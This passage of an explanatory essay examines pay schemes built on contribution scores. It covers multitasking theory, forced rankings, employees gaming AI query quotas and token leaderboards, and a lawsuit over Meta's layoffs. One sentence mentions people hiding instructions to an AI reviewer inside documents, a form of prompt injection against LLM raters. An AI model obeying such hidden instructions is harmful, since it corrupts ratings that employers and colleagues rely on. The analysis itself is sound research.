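V₁ is the value of another hour of the measured task, and V₂ is the value of another hour of the unmeasured one. k is the number of hours of the unmeasured task the employee drops for each hour she adds to the measured one. In the denominator, r is how much she dislikes uncertain pay, σ² is the size of the random error in the score, and c is how steeply the burden of extra measured work rises.

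For Eva, k is 1, so the upper half is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Taken literally, this means the company should charge her for coding. She could avoid the charge by leaving some of her work unrecorded, so in practice the lowest sensible bonus is zero. If she did most of her helping in spare moments, and each extra hour of coding displaced only 0.3 hours of helping, the upper half would be 0.55 and a bonus would make sense. If helping made her own coding easier, for instance because answering questions about the program taught her how it works, k would be negative and the bonus should be even larger.

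The random error σ² appears only in the denominator. A more accurate way of scoring code reduces σ², which justifies a larger bonus if the numerator is positive. If the numerator is negative, a bonus is a mistake however accurate the score is. Reliability tests on an LLM rater therefore don't settle whether an employer should pay people by its ratings.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest redesigning jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for a salary. This suits a factory where one worker runs the machines and another maintains them, but it suits Eva's company less well because the person who wrote a piece of code is often best able to explain it.

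The company could also award points for helping. If an hour of helping earned less than 1 point, Eva would still only code. If it earned more, she would have a reason to keep helping, or keep recording help, after the ten useful hours. The company would need to award more than 1 point an hour and stop at ten hours, so it would have to know how much help colleagues need.

Holmström and Milgrom offer indirect evidence for the model. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, when each person's sales were hard to measure. The owner of a franchised fast-food restaurant kept at least 90% of any extra sales, while the manager of an identical restaurant owned by the chain typically got no incentive pay. Other explanations could fit these patterns, since a franchise owner has also invested in the business. The field experiment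 in Chinese factories is closer to a direct test.

Holmström and Milgrom's theory gives some support to scoring remote workers. An employer can protect unmeasured work by limiting what else people do during office hours, but cannot easily do that in their homes. The theory therefore predicts that people who work at home will have more performance-related pay. For offices in general, however, Holmström and Milgrom warn that rewarding individual projects would be dangerous when people also do team work in which their separate contributions are hard to assess. Most of the jobs to which employers now apply contribution scoring fit that description.

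### Fixed standards and rankings

A company that wants to attach money to a score can pay everybody who reaches a fixed standard, or it can pay the people who outscore their colleagues. A fixed standard does less harm in Eva's case, as long as it is modest:

| Rule | Hours coding | Hours helping | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 30 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Bonus for every point | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
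| Bonus for reaching 30 points | 30 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Bonus for reaching 36 points | 36 | 4 | 36 | 42 |

With a standard of 30 points, Eva gains nothing by scoring 31, so she still has time to help. But the right standard is hard to choose, and AI tools have made it harder by changing how much code engineers produce in a normal week. Commits per engineer at Anthropic rose about fivefold between December 2025 and August 2026, so a standard based on the December figures would have been trivial to meet by the summer.

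Ranking employees against each other cancels out anything that affects everyone's score alike, such as a week-long outage or an update that makes the LLM rater more generous. The company also knows in advance how many bonuses it will pay, and a lenient manager cannot rate the whole team as excellent.

But ranking makes employees lose more by helping a colleague. Suppose Eva can spend an hour coding, which would earn her 1 point, or helping Ben, which would add 1.5 points to his score. If the company pays by the point, she gives up 1 point by helping. If it ranks her against Ben, helping moves the gap between them by 2.5 points in his favour. Ranking also makes lowering Ben's score by a point as useful to Eva as earning one herself.

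*Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which supervisors rated workers on a real task, and each worker's bonus depended on the rating. Some supervisors could give any ratings they liked, while others had to follow a forced distribution, giving different grades to different workers. Productivity was about 6% to 12% higher under the forced distribution.

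The gain was less clear when participants had already worked under the free ratings. This result may be the more relevant one for companies, because most employees have worked under a milder system before their company introduces a ranking. The forced distribution did more harm than good when the researchers gave workers a simple way to sabotage each other. Office workers usually have simple ways to do this too. For example, a reviewer can leave a rival's pull request unread until after the quarter ends, and it would be hard to prove that the delay was deliberate.

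This is a single laboratory experiment, and Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021) knew of no other study that compared a forced distribution with ratings that supervisors chose freely.

Forced grades also cause errors in small teams. Suppose a tenth of a company's employees are poor contributors, spread across teams at random. About 35% of ten-person teams would have none, and about 26% would have two or more. A rule that every manager must name exactly one would be wrong in both kinds of team, even if managers knew precisely how much each person contributed.

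Microsoft for years used a system of this type, which its staff and the press called stack ranking. Managers graded employees against one another on a scale of one to five. An update to Miller (2012), in *Integrating Performance Management and Rewards at Microsoft*, reports that the company announced the end of the system in November 2013. The decision shows that Microsoft's managers came to think the system wasn't worth keeping, but it is weaker evidence that ranking had lowered output, because nobody can observe the same company over the same years without ranking.

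### What happens to helping

Ordinary workplaces provide better evidence on how contests affect helping. Drago and Garvey's *Incentives for Helping on the Job* (1998) found that Australian employees helped each other less and worked harder on their own tasks where promotion incentives were strong. Piece rates and profit-sharing appeared to have little effect on helping. This pattern is what we would expect if competition discourages helping, because a worker on piece rates loses only time by helping, while a candidate for promotion also strengthens a rival.

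The data come from a 1988 survey, which a 1993 working paper of the same name describes in detail. The researchers had usable answers from 839 employees at 23 workplaces. They asked people whether their colleagues refused to let others use their equipment, tools or machinery, rather than how helpful they were themselves. They estimated the value of winning a promotion from how much more some people in each work group earned than their experience, schooling and occupation would predict.

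The effect was moderate. In the groups with longer-serving staff, raising the expected prize from about $30 to $63 a week lowered the estimated chance that colleagues never refused from 51.5% to 47.3%. The harm was smaller in groups that met their supervisor often to discuss targets, perhaps because the supervisor could then see who was helping and take it into account.

Over 80% of respondents worked in manufacturing, and lending a tool is a small favour. Spending an afternoon explaining a program to a colleague takes much more effort, so the effect could be larger in an office, but the survey can't show whether it is. The working paper's estimates also became less certain when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between workplaces.

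Evidence from office staff is similar. *Helpless in finance* (2009) surveyed people in the finance industry whose pay depended on their individual performance, and found that those who said they did not help their co-workers earned significantly more. People who are good at selling may have less time for colleagues, so the survey does not prove that refusing to help raised anyone's pay. It does suggest that an ambitious new employee who looked at who earns most would learn not to help.

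### Raises for a rising score

Shopify's pay system, Mastery, falls somewhere between a fixed standard and a ranking. According to HR Grapevine's *Shopify offers employees pay raises for upskilling* (2024), the company launched it in February 2024 and gave each of its 8,300 employees a score for their skills and impact. The aim was to let people earn more without climbing the usual corporate ladder.

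According to The Information, which spoke to a Shopify manager and a former employee, only people whose score rose during a review period could get a raise. One executive said employees could raise their score by improving their expertise. But some employees understood that the company compared their improvement with that of colleagues at the same level, so they felt they were competing for raises. A Shopify spokesperson told PYMNTS, for *Shopify Aims to Reward Employees' Improvements of Craft* (2024), that the system focuses on the individual's own growth. Both accounts could be accurate, because if a company has a fixed sum for raises, employees compete for it even when each score depends only on its owner's work.

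Paying for a rise in the score has two drawbacks whether or not colleagues compete. An excellent employee whose score stays level gets nothing, while a mediocre one who improves gets a raise. Changes in a score are also much noisier than the score itself. If two periods' scores each have a reliability of r and correlate with each other at q, the reliability of the change between them is

(r − q) / (1 − q).

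If r is 0.8 and q is 0.7, the result is 0.33, so only a third of the variation in the changes would reflect real change. Shopify's figures could be better or worse, but any employer that copies the rule needs a more reliable score than it would need to pay people by their level.

### When paying for a measure works

Incentives can work very well when the measure is good. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that profits rose along with output after the car-glass company Safelite introduced piece rates. More than a dozen case studies, in work ranging from tree planting to steel production, link similar schemes to higher output.

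Safelite's measure, the number of windscreens fitted, was close to what the company sold. Installers could not easily raise it without fitting more glass. Speed could have lowered quality, but a badly fitted windscreen leaks or breaks, the customer comes back, and the company knows who fitted it. Safelite made installers fix their own faulty work without extra pay. In Holmström and Milgrom's formula, k was small because installers had little valuable unmeasured work to neglect.

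Some office jobs come close to this. A clerk who processes routine claims alone could earn a bonus for each one, if the company checks a random sample for overpayments as well as underpayments, which Kerr's insurer did not do. A support agent who answers simple questions could earn points only for customers who don't write again about the same problem. A programmer like Eva is much further from Safelite's installers, because a quarter of her week goes to work that appears in other people's results.

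An employer that isn't sure which kind of job it has can find out by introducing the bonus in randomly chosen teams before it pays everybody by the score. It can then compare the teams on things that earn no points, such as how long colleagues wait for a review and how quickly new employees learn the job. In Eva's company, the teams with the bonus would have scores a third higher, but their new employees would be waiting for help.

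## How employees game the score

An employee games a score when she raises it without adding value, for example by splitting one change into five commits. Eva, the programmer who stopped helping colleagues once her company paid her by the point, was not gaming her score, because she wrote useful code for every point she earned. The best evidence on how often employees game scores comes from a company that counted their questions to a chatbot.

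### A quota of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company in China. In March 2025 the company gave its staff outside production an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required all of these employees, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the quota got a warning the first time, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. The assistant showed each employee a running total.

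Many employees used the assistant for the first time after the quota began, and by the end of June 59.1% of staff had used it at least once. The other four in ten or so had ignored a compulsory quota for three months, so enforcement was probably patchy.

Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. If employees had asked questions only when they needed answers, their totals would not cluster at one number. Use also rose before the deadline, from about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month to 7–8% on each of the last few days.

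The study also had the text of every query, which is unusual in research on gaming. The researchers counted a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one the same employee had sent that month, or if a language model judged it personal or off-task. By that definition, 31% of the queries were low quality. In a check of 1,000 queries, the model agreed with the majority of three human readers at a kappa of 0.815.

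The 31% is only a rough estimate of gaming. It may include employees who repeated a question in the hope of a better answer, or who asked for a recipe because they wanted one. But it leaves out anyone who reworded the same question each time, or who asked a sensible question about a product without needing the answer, so the true share could well be higher.

After three months, branches reported that staff found 200 queries too time-consuming, and headquarters cut the quota to 100 without looking at what people had been asking. Some branches treated the memo announcing the cut as an instruction and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December. Because the branches didn't all switch at once, the researchers could compare branches under the two quotas in the same month.

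| | Quota of 200 | Quota of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who submitted exactly the quota | 12% | 11% |
| Users who exceeded the quota by more than a tenth | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Switching to the lower quota cut queries by an average of about 29 per employee per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of those, or about 90%. All other queries fell by about three, well within the margin of error, and the number that the model rated most relevant to the employee's job rose by 11.5.

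Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, which is the most striking result but also the least certain. The researchers could see individual output only for sales staff, so the estimate rests on just over 500 people in eight branches, and a conventional 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%. The result held when they left out any one branch. Saved time can hardly explain all of the increase, because 26 pointless queries at two minutes each take less than an hour a month. Salespeople may also have used the assistant for better purposes, or had fewer queries to rush through at the end of the month when they should have been selling. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with the data they have.

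The study covers one company and one tool. The quota of 200 began everywhere on the same day, so the researchers can estimate the effect of the cut but not of the quota itself. They also don't know whether employees used the answers they got. Still, a sum that was tiny compared with a bonus or a promotion was enough to make people send thousands of questions they didn't care about.

### Token leaderboards

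In 2026 several American technology companies had a similar experience with tokens, the pieces of text, roughly four characters each, by which AI companies measure and charge for use. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which an employee built to count the tokens used by Meta's more than 85,000 employees. It listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Munis estimates that the top user's 281 billion tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

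Some employees left AI agents running for hours to push up their totals. Gergely collected accounts from inside several companies for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Engineers at Meta told him that the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages.

Microsoft had its own leaderboard, and one fairly new engineer there, worried about job security, wanted to avoid looking like somebody who used too little AI, not to win. The engineer asked the AI questions when reading the documentation would have been faster, had it build prototypes of features nobody planned to release, and gave it jobs that would have been quicker by hand. Gergely heard of similar behaviour at Salesforce, where a small program on each engineer's computer displayed a minimum expected spend ($100 on one coding tool and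 $70 on another). Engineers could also look up what any colleague had spent, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone aims for 10% above last month's average, spending nearly doubles in seven months without anyone trying to come first.

An anonymous source in *Salesforce Is Tracking How Employees Use AI* (Semjonova, 2026) said the company kept a leaderboard linked to staff profiles and noted who did badly on it. Salesforce replied that it has no companywide leaderboards and uses its dashboards to understand adoption. This does not rule out leaderboards in particular departments.

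Amazon's leaderboard was called Kirorank, after the company's coding tool Kiro. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* cites a Financial Times report that employees gave AI agents unnecessary tasks to climb it. Amazon had told staff that their token use would not count in performance reviews. Roytburg's (2026) *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* reports that several employees told the newspaper they thought managers were watching anyway. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

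Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We may be flying blind’* that Amazon shut down Kirorank on May 29. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that the inflated use had cost the company money, and asked them not to use AI just for the sake of using it. How Meta's leaderboard ended is less clear. It went down two days after the press reported on it, and the notice that replaced it gave the sharing of its data outside the company as the reason and didn't mention waste. Meta says the employee who built it took it down by choice, while Gergely writes that Meta abolished it.

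Accounts also differ on who was responsible for Kirorank. Amazon says a group of employees created it and that it was never an official tool, whereas Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) describes Amazon itself as ranking its developers. Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, so even if the leaderboard was unofficial, the developers on it are unlikely to have seen it as a harmless game.

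Nobody knows how much of the token use was gaming. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that reports of staff inflating their use are still anecdotal. They matched token use to commits for 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, over five weeks. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was between 39 and 240 times the 10th.

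Much of that difference is probably honest work. In a company survey, nearly nine in ten of technical staff's evaluations of their AI agents mentioned using them that week for something other than writing code, such as analysis, research or planning. A token count is therefore a poor guide to output even if nobody cheats, and somebody who wastes tokens to look productive is hard to tell apart from a colleague who spends the week investigating a difficult fault.

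One long-serving Meta engineer told Gergely they suspected the leaderboard may have done what the company wanted, since heavy use by engineers produces records that could help train Meta's next coding model. If an employer does want more use for its own sake, employees who ask pointless questions to raise their scores are partly doing what it wants.

### Rewards for open-source activity

Programmers have gamed automatic scores on public code for much longer. GitHub profiles used to show counters for a developer's current and longest runs of consecutive days with a contribution. In May 2016 GitHub removed both counters without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) used the removal and records of 433,138 developers to estimate how much of the activity had been for the sake of the counters.

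Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in early 2016 passed 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in early 2017. During streaks of 60 days or more, developers made just one contribution, the minimum needed to keep the streak going, on 36% of days in the year before the removal and 32% in the year after. Before the removal, the share was above 40% near the end of long streaks. Weekend work fell only slightly, even among people with long streaks.

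Moldon and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the single contributions, although they suspect it was low. Year-to-year differences can have other causes. The sudden drop right after the removal is stronger evidence, as is the fact that developers who followed each other became less alike in their streaks. Many people who had publicly set out to code for 100 days in a row stopped almost exactly at 100, both before and after the change, so a round number can work as a target even without a counter.

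Even a small prize attracts much cruder behaviour than streak counters, which offered no reward. The hosting company DigitalOcean runs Hacktoberfest every October to encourage work on open-source software. In 2020 anyone who submitted four pull requests during the month could get a free T-shirt. Volunteers who maintain public projects received a flood of worthless changes, such as an extra adjective in a project's description, and within days DigitalOcean changed the rules to count only projects that had opted in.

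In 2024 the project tea.xyz started a scheme to pay developers of open-source packages (bundles of code that other programs can reuse) in cryptocurrency. The scheme used a score that gave credit to packages that others depended on, so people published empty or nearly empty packages that listed one another as dependencies. In November 2025 Amazon's security researchers reported finding more than 150,000 packages linked to the scheme in npm, the main public store of JavaScript code.

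The same trick would work on the network measures that some employers use to value code. In the shop program with four functions, the invoice function and the cart function each had a PageRank of 0.15. If the author of the invoice function adds six functions that only call it, its PageRank rises to 0.28 and the cart function's falls to 0.05.

Employees would rarely go as far as the people who flooded npm, who could open as many accounts as they liked. An employer knows who its employees are and can dismiss them, and their colleagues would complain about a stream of empty pull requests. Employees who game the score are therefore more likely to do things that look like real work, such as rewriting a function that was already fine or leaving a review comment that restates the code.

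The streak counters are closer to office life, because they affected when people worked even though no payment or threat was involved. An employer who shows scores to the whole team "just for information" can expect a similar effect. Gaming also takes up other people's time. At Hacktoberfest, volunteers had to read and reject the junk submissions, and on the payment page the reviewer C would have to do the same, probably without earning a point.

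### Writing for an AI reader

Once a language model reads the records, an employee can raise a score by describing the same work differently. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information. There is little published evidence on how often people write this way to improve a rating.

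C found that the new payment page would charge some customers twice, but her comment on the pull request was one blunt sentence. She could also post a message in the project channel explaining that she had found and prevented a billing fault, how she noticed it and how many customers it would have affected. The message would be true, a model would be much more likely to give her credit, and her colleagues would learn something. Similarly, D could write a note about the lunch conversation that led to the new design. Some writing for an AI reader therefore makes up for a weakness in contribution scoring by recording work that would otherwise leave little or no trace.

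Employees can describe routine work in ways that raise its score. Suppose the rubric reserves a 5 for faults caused by several systems at once. An employee who has read it can describe an ordinary repair as a problem that spanned the payment, invoicing and refund systems, and a model that sees only the description cannot check this. A chatbot can write such a description in seconds. LLM raters are sensitive to misleading comments and may favour machine-written prose, so the wording can help even when the employee doesn't lie.

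Self-reviews are the easiest to game because the employee supplies all of the evidence. The five bullet points that US federal workers had to send each week would have had the same weakness if a model had scored them. Some writers also hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a document, where a human reader won't notice them.

Even honest self-description becomes wasteful if everybody does it for the ranking. If each of 1,000 employees spends half an hour a week making their work easier for a model to notice, the company loses 500 hours a week, or about twelve full-time jobs. The ranking may end up the same, except that quiet people and those who write less fluently in the company's language would drop.

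An employer can limit the effect of gaming by having the model rate the work itself instead of the author's summary. It can also check for the problem by rating the same past work with and without the author's description. If the ranking changes a lot, the ratings depend heavily on how people write about their work.

### A doubled target that programmers seem to have met honestly

A demanding target doesn't always produce empty work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that productivity, measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month, should double within a year with the help of AI. Across 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, the average per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

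They then checked whether developers had simply gamed the pull request count. If developers had been reacting to the announcement, the count should have jumped soon afterward for everyone. The change at that date was small, and most of each developer's gain came after they started using AI and grew with use. Splitting work into smaller pieces should have made pull requests shrink, but the median grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so the extra pull requests weren't mostly routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, although the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

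The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. This is good evidence that the programmers didn't reach the target by faking work. The result was very different at the medical-device company, perhaps because a merged pull request has to pass some review, while anybody can type a pointless question.

The target applied to the whole organisation, however, so the study is a weaker test of what programmers do when their own pay depends on the count. The checks are also better suited to detecting gaming from before AI agents, when the easiest way to raise a count of pull requests was to split one change into several or submit trivial ones. Both would show up as small pull requests. With an agent, the easiest way may be to request another feature that no customer wanted. That produces a large pull request with "feature" in the title,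 which would pass the tests for both size and type. He and colleagues accept that their checks are evidence against gaming and don't show what the extra code was worth.

The flat rate of reversals is only partly reassuring, because the number of reversals rose. The researchers estimated that a developer's pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8 and reversals by a factor of 1.4. A developer who used to merge 100 pull requests, four of them reversals, would now merge 180, with between five and six reversals. The share would fall from 4% to about 3%, but the number of changes that had to be undone would rise by 40%.

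A change gets reversed only if someone notices a fault, and people at this company had less chance to notice one. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Over the same period, the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. These reviews may be good at finding faults, but the study doesn't test that.

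Programmers also often fix a fault with another change instead of undoing the original, particularly if later work depends on it. He and colleagues looked for such fixes and found that, in the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than a new feature. They couldn't see whether a fix concerned the same files, so they treat the result as only suggestive.

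Counting reversals also fails to catch code that is useless but harmless. Nobody needs to undo a feature that nobody uses, so a programmer who adds ten of them will still score well on this measure. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap between the number of new apps and their use. Code that is hard to maintain causes trouble too slowly to show up in the same year's figures. To judge whether doubled output was worthwhile, an employer could check after six months which features customers use, how many faults reached them, and how long a different programmer needs to change the code.

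### Finding gaming in the records

The records behind a score usually contain evidence of any gaming. Economists have long looked for gaming in patterns such as changes in timing around the end of a financial year or suspicious runs of answers in school tests.

The clearest sign of gaming is bunching, where an unusual number of employees land exactly on a quota. Suppose 1,000 employees use a tool with a quota of 200 queries a month, and 120 of them submit exactly 200. If about five people submit each nearby total, such as 195 or 205, then roughly 115 of the 120 stopped at 200 because of the quota. A ranking has no threshold, so gaming looks different. At Salesforce, where engineers could see each other's spending, the signs would be a cluster just above the average and an average that keeps rising.

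A surge before the deadline is harder to interpret, because some work naturally piles up at the end of a period, as when an accounts department closes its monthly books. The employer should compare the surge with activity in the months before the target existed, or with work that doesn't count towards the score. If pull requests surge in the last week of the quarter but messages, meetings and customer orders don't, the score is the likely cause.

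Exact repetition is easy to find, but a chatbot can reword a question 50 times, so employers have to judge content to catch such filler. Gong and colleagues built a second measure that compared the meaning of each query with descriptions of the company's business and the employee's role, and its results were similar to those of their main measure. Another sign of gaming is minimal work at regular intervals, such as the single contributions people made to maintain their GitHub streaks.

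These checks are better at showing that a measure is flawed than at showing who is gaming it. An employee who submits exactly 200 queries has probably stopped because of the quota, but all 200 may have been useful. Anyone who knows about the checks can avoid detection by sending 207 queries spread evenly over the month. An employer will therefore learn most by running the checks before announcing them and treating a bad result as a reason to fix the target. Punishing people based on the results mainly teaches others to game the score more carefully.

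The most informative test is to relax the target in some teams and see what work stops. This happened by accident at the medical-device company, but an employer could do it deliberately in randomly chosen teams. Work that people do for its own sake should continue.

### Lowering or changing the target

Lowering a quota reduces gaming because employees have fewer questions to invent. For example, an employee with 60 real questions a month must invent 140 to meet a quota of 200, but only 40 to meet a quota of 100. A colleague with 150 real questions must invent 50 under the higher quota and none under the lower one. Both still ask all their real questions when the quota is lowered, which is roughly what the study found.

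A lower quota could remove a useful push, since some people might have discovered good uses for the assistant while struggling to reach 200. That effect doesn't seem to have been large at the medical-device company, where real use hardly changed and first-time use even rose briefly after branches switched. But Gong and colleagues compared only two quotas, so the best one might be 50, or one that falls as staff gain experience. After the cut, a small cluster of employees still stopped near the old target of 200.

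An employer can keep measuring token use without making it a contest. Shopify renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard" and added an automatic cut-off for sudden jumps in spending. Its head of engineering also asks the heaviest users what they are building, which is awkward for anyone who has been wasting tokens. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft has limited what engineers can spend on AI. A limit caps the waste but doesn't stop engineers from wasting a modest number of tokens to avoid looking idle.

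According to heise, Amazon replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", which track how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. It has also told its engineers that usage isn't the goal, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. An idle agent can't inflate the new measure as easily, but a developer could still split one change into many small releases, and somebody has to decide which code is meaningful.

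Rewarding results would be better still where the employer can verify them. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents either used as many tokens as possible or tried to get correct results at the lowest cost. The agents that aimed for results cost much less and did slightly better. But the researchers told the agents what to aim for, so the simulation shows how wasteful it is to maximize tokens, not how employees would respond to a bonus. Its tasks also had answers that a computer could check, unlike most office work. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that companies use token counts for budgeting at most, and judge work done with agents by evidence about the tasks and their outcomes.

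A new measure gives the employer fairly reliable data until employees learn how to raise their scores. But its scores can't be compared with those from earlier years, so a company that changes its measure every year can't pay people for improving on last year's score.

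## Testing the score for unfairness

Even when nobody games a score, it can rank some groups of employees too low. People who are away for part of the year have less recorded work. Some employees get more of the work that isn't recorded or earns no points. And a reviewer or an LLM rater may judge the same piece of work more harshly depending on who wrote it. An employer has to test for each of these problems separately, because correcting one doesn't correct the others. For example, dividing a score by weeks worked doesn't help a programmer whose manager always asks her to train new staff.

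### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of the employees it had chosen to lay off sued anonymously on July 13 in a federal court in northern California. They allege that Meta used AI systems to decide whom to lay off and that these systems treated protected leave as poor performance. Protected leave is time off for reasons such as illness, childbirth or family care, and US law forbids employers to hold it against an employee.

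The plaintiffs describe a "constellation" of internal systems that scored, ranked and selected staff. Their list, as reported in Sellers's *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (2026), includes Metamate, Meta's internal chatbot; "second brain" agents that employees had trained on their own messages and documents; dashboards of token use; AI-assisted performance reviews; and productivity scores that Meta allegedly drew from activity on company computers, such as keystrokes and browser history. The dashboards sorted people by how far they had adopted AI, with labels such as "AI Native" and "AI Enabled", according to the complaint as quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026).

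The plaintiffs' central claim is that Meta kept the systems running while they were on leave, so their scores fell. ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers on medical, parental leave* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on protected leave. All 26 plaintiffs had taken such leave, including eight women who took pregnancy or maternity leave, four men who took parental leave, and one woman who cared for a relative. Another plaintiff says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him chosen for the layoffs. If that is true, a person discriminated against him, whether or not software was involved.

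Meta denies nearly all of this. Linh Doan, a human resources director, declared under oath to the court that business leaders made the selections using documented, neutral criteria. Sellers lists the criteria as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. Doan stated that AI made no selection decision and that Meta chose none of the 26 because of leave or disability. Meta also denies basing layoffs or performance reviews on AI usage, according to Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...*.

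Doan's account and the plaintiffs' complaint could both be partly right, because past performance ratings are among the neutral criteria. A manager can make every decision himself and still dismiss somebody for taking leave, if he relies on a rating that fell because of the leave. *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, similarly argues that human review adds little when a manager simply approves a ranking built on flawed inputs. Much therefore depends on what went into Meta's ratings. The plaintiffs say the ratings took AI adoption into account, which Meta denies.

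On July 17 Judge William Orrick refused to issue a temporary restraining order that would have stopped the dismissals from taking effect on July 22. The plaintiffs had signed agreements to settle disputes with Meta by arbitration, a private alternative to court, and wanted to keep their jobs until the arbitration was decided. Orrick found that they had raised "serious questions" about the merits but hadn't shown they were likely to win. He wrote that they could not prove how Meta had chosen people because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". He said the arbitration would have to test whether Meta's witnesses were credible, as Black (2026) reports in *'Wave of the Future'*.

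He also found that most of the harm could be repaired, since an arbitrator could later compensate people for lost pay, health insurance and shares. He was less sure about four plaintiffs whose work visas depended on Meta. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes his view that "loss of immigration is different", because they would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He ordered Meta to explain how it had selected them. He left open the possibility of changing his mind if the plaintiffs found evidence of "whether and how AI was used", according to Carrier Management (2026).

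At the next hearing, on August 24, Judge Orrick thought the Meta workers were unlikely to win a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order to preserve their jobs and benefits (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He said that their claims probably belonged in arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. They had already begun proceedings at the American Arbitration Association. As of that hearing, no court had found that Meta used AI to choose whom to lay off or that it discriminated against anybody.

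The outcome may never become public, because each employee must go through individual, confidential arbitration. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers in other cases, told Wiessner that an employee who proved in arbitration that a system discriminated would have no way to share this with colleagues. The 26 plaintiffs all took leave, so their cases alone can't show that Meta dismissed people who took leave more often than others. That would require counting the people who took leave among all Meta's staff and among the 8,000, and only Meta has those records.

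### Adjusting for leave and part-time work

An absence lowers a raw count, whether or not the claims about Meta are true. Suppose Maya, a programmer, merged 60 changes last year in 26 weeks of work and was on parental leave for the rest. Her colleague Tom worked all 52 weeks and merged 100. Tom is well ahead on the raw count, but Maya merged 2.3 changes per week worked and Tom merged 1.9, so she is 20% ahead on the weekly rate.

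The employer has to take the absent weeks out of the measurement period, which a dashboard with a fixed window doesn't do. If the dashboard averages the last 13 weeks and Maya returned five weeks ago, it includes eight weeks of zeros and shows her rate as 0.9 instead of 2.3. According to Holland & Hart, one of the Meta plaintiffs similarly alleges that the system treated her leave as a gap in her use of AI when it should have excluded those weeks.

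The employer could also exclude the weeks just before and after Maya's leave. She probably spent the last fortnight before it handing over her projects and the first fortnight back learning what had changed, including new AI tools that Tom had used for months. The employer should also count each change in the week she created it. If it uses the merge date, she gets no credit for changes merged while she is away, because those weeks are excluded.

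Chance affects an employee's weekly rate more when they have spent less time at work. If changes come more or less at random, Maya's rate has a standard error of about 0.3 changes a week and Tom's about 0.2, so her lead of 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

This noise matters most when the employer only looks at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose a score covering a full year correlates with true contribution at 0.8, and the variance of its random error is inversely proportional to the number of weeks covered. The company flags the lowest tenth of its staff. Scores for employees who worked half the year will be more spread out, so about 14% of them will fall below the cutoff even if they contribute as much per week as everyone else, compared with 10% of full-year employees.

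Statisticians often correct for this by pulling each score towards the average, and pulling noisier scores further. This leaves only about 7% of the half-year group below the cutoff. But only about 7% would reach the top tenth, so a company that uses the same scores for bonuses would deny them to some excellent employees who had a child.

It is probably better to add Maya's last 26 weeks before the leave, so that the score covers the same amount of working time for everyone. Those weeks may be hard to compare with recent ones, because AI tools have changed how much code engineers produce. The employer can deal with this by comparing each of Maya's weeks with what colleagues in the same role did that week, then averaging the results.

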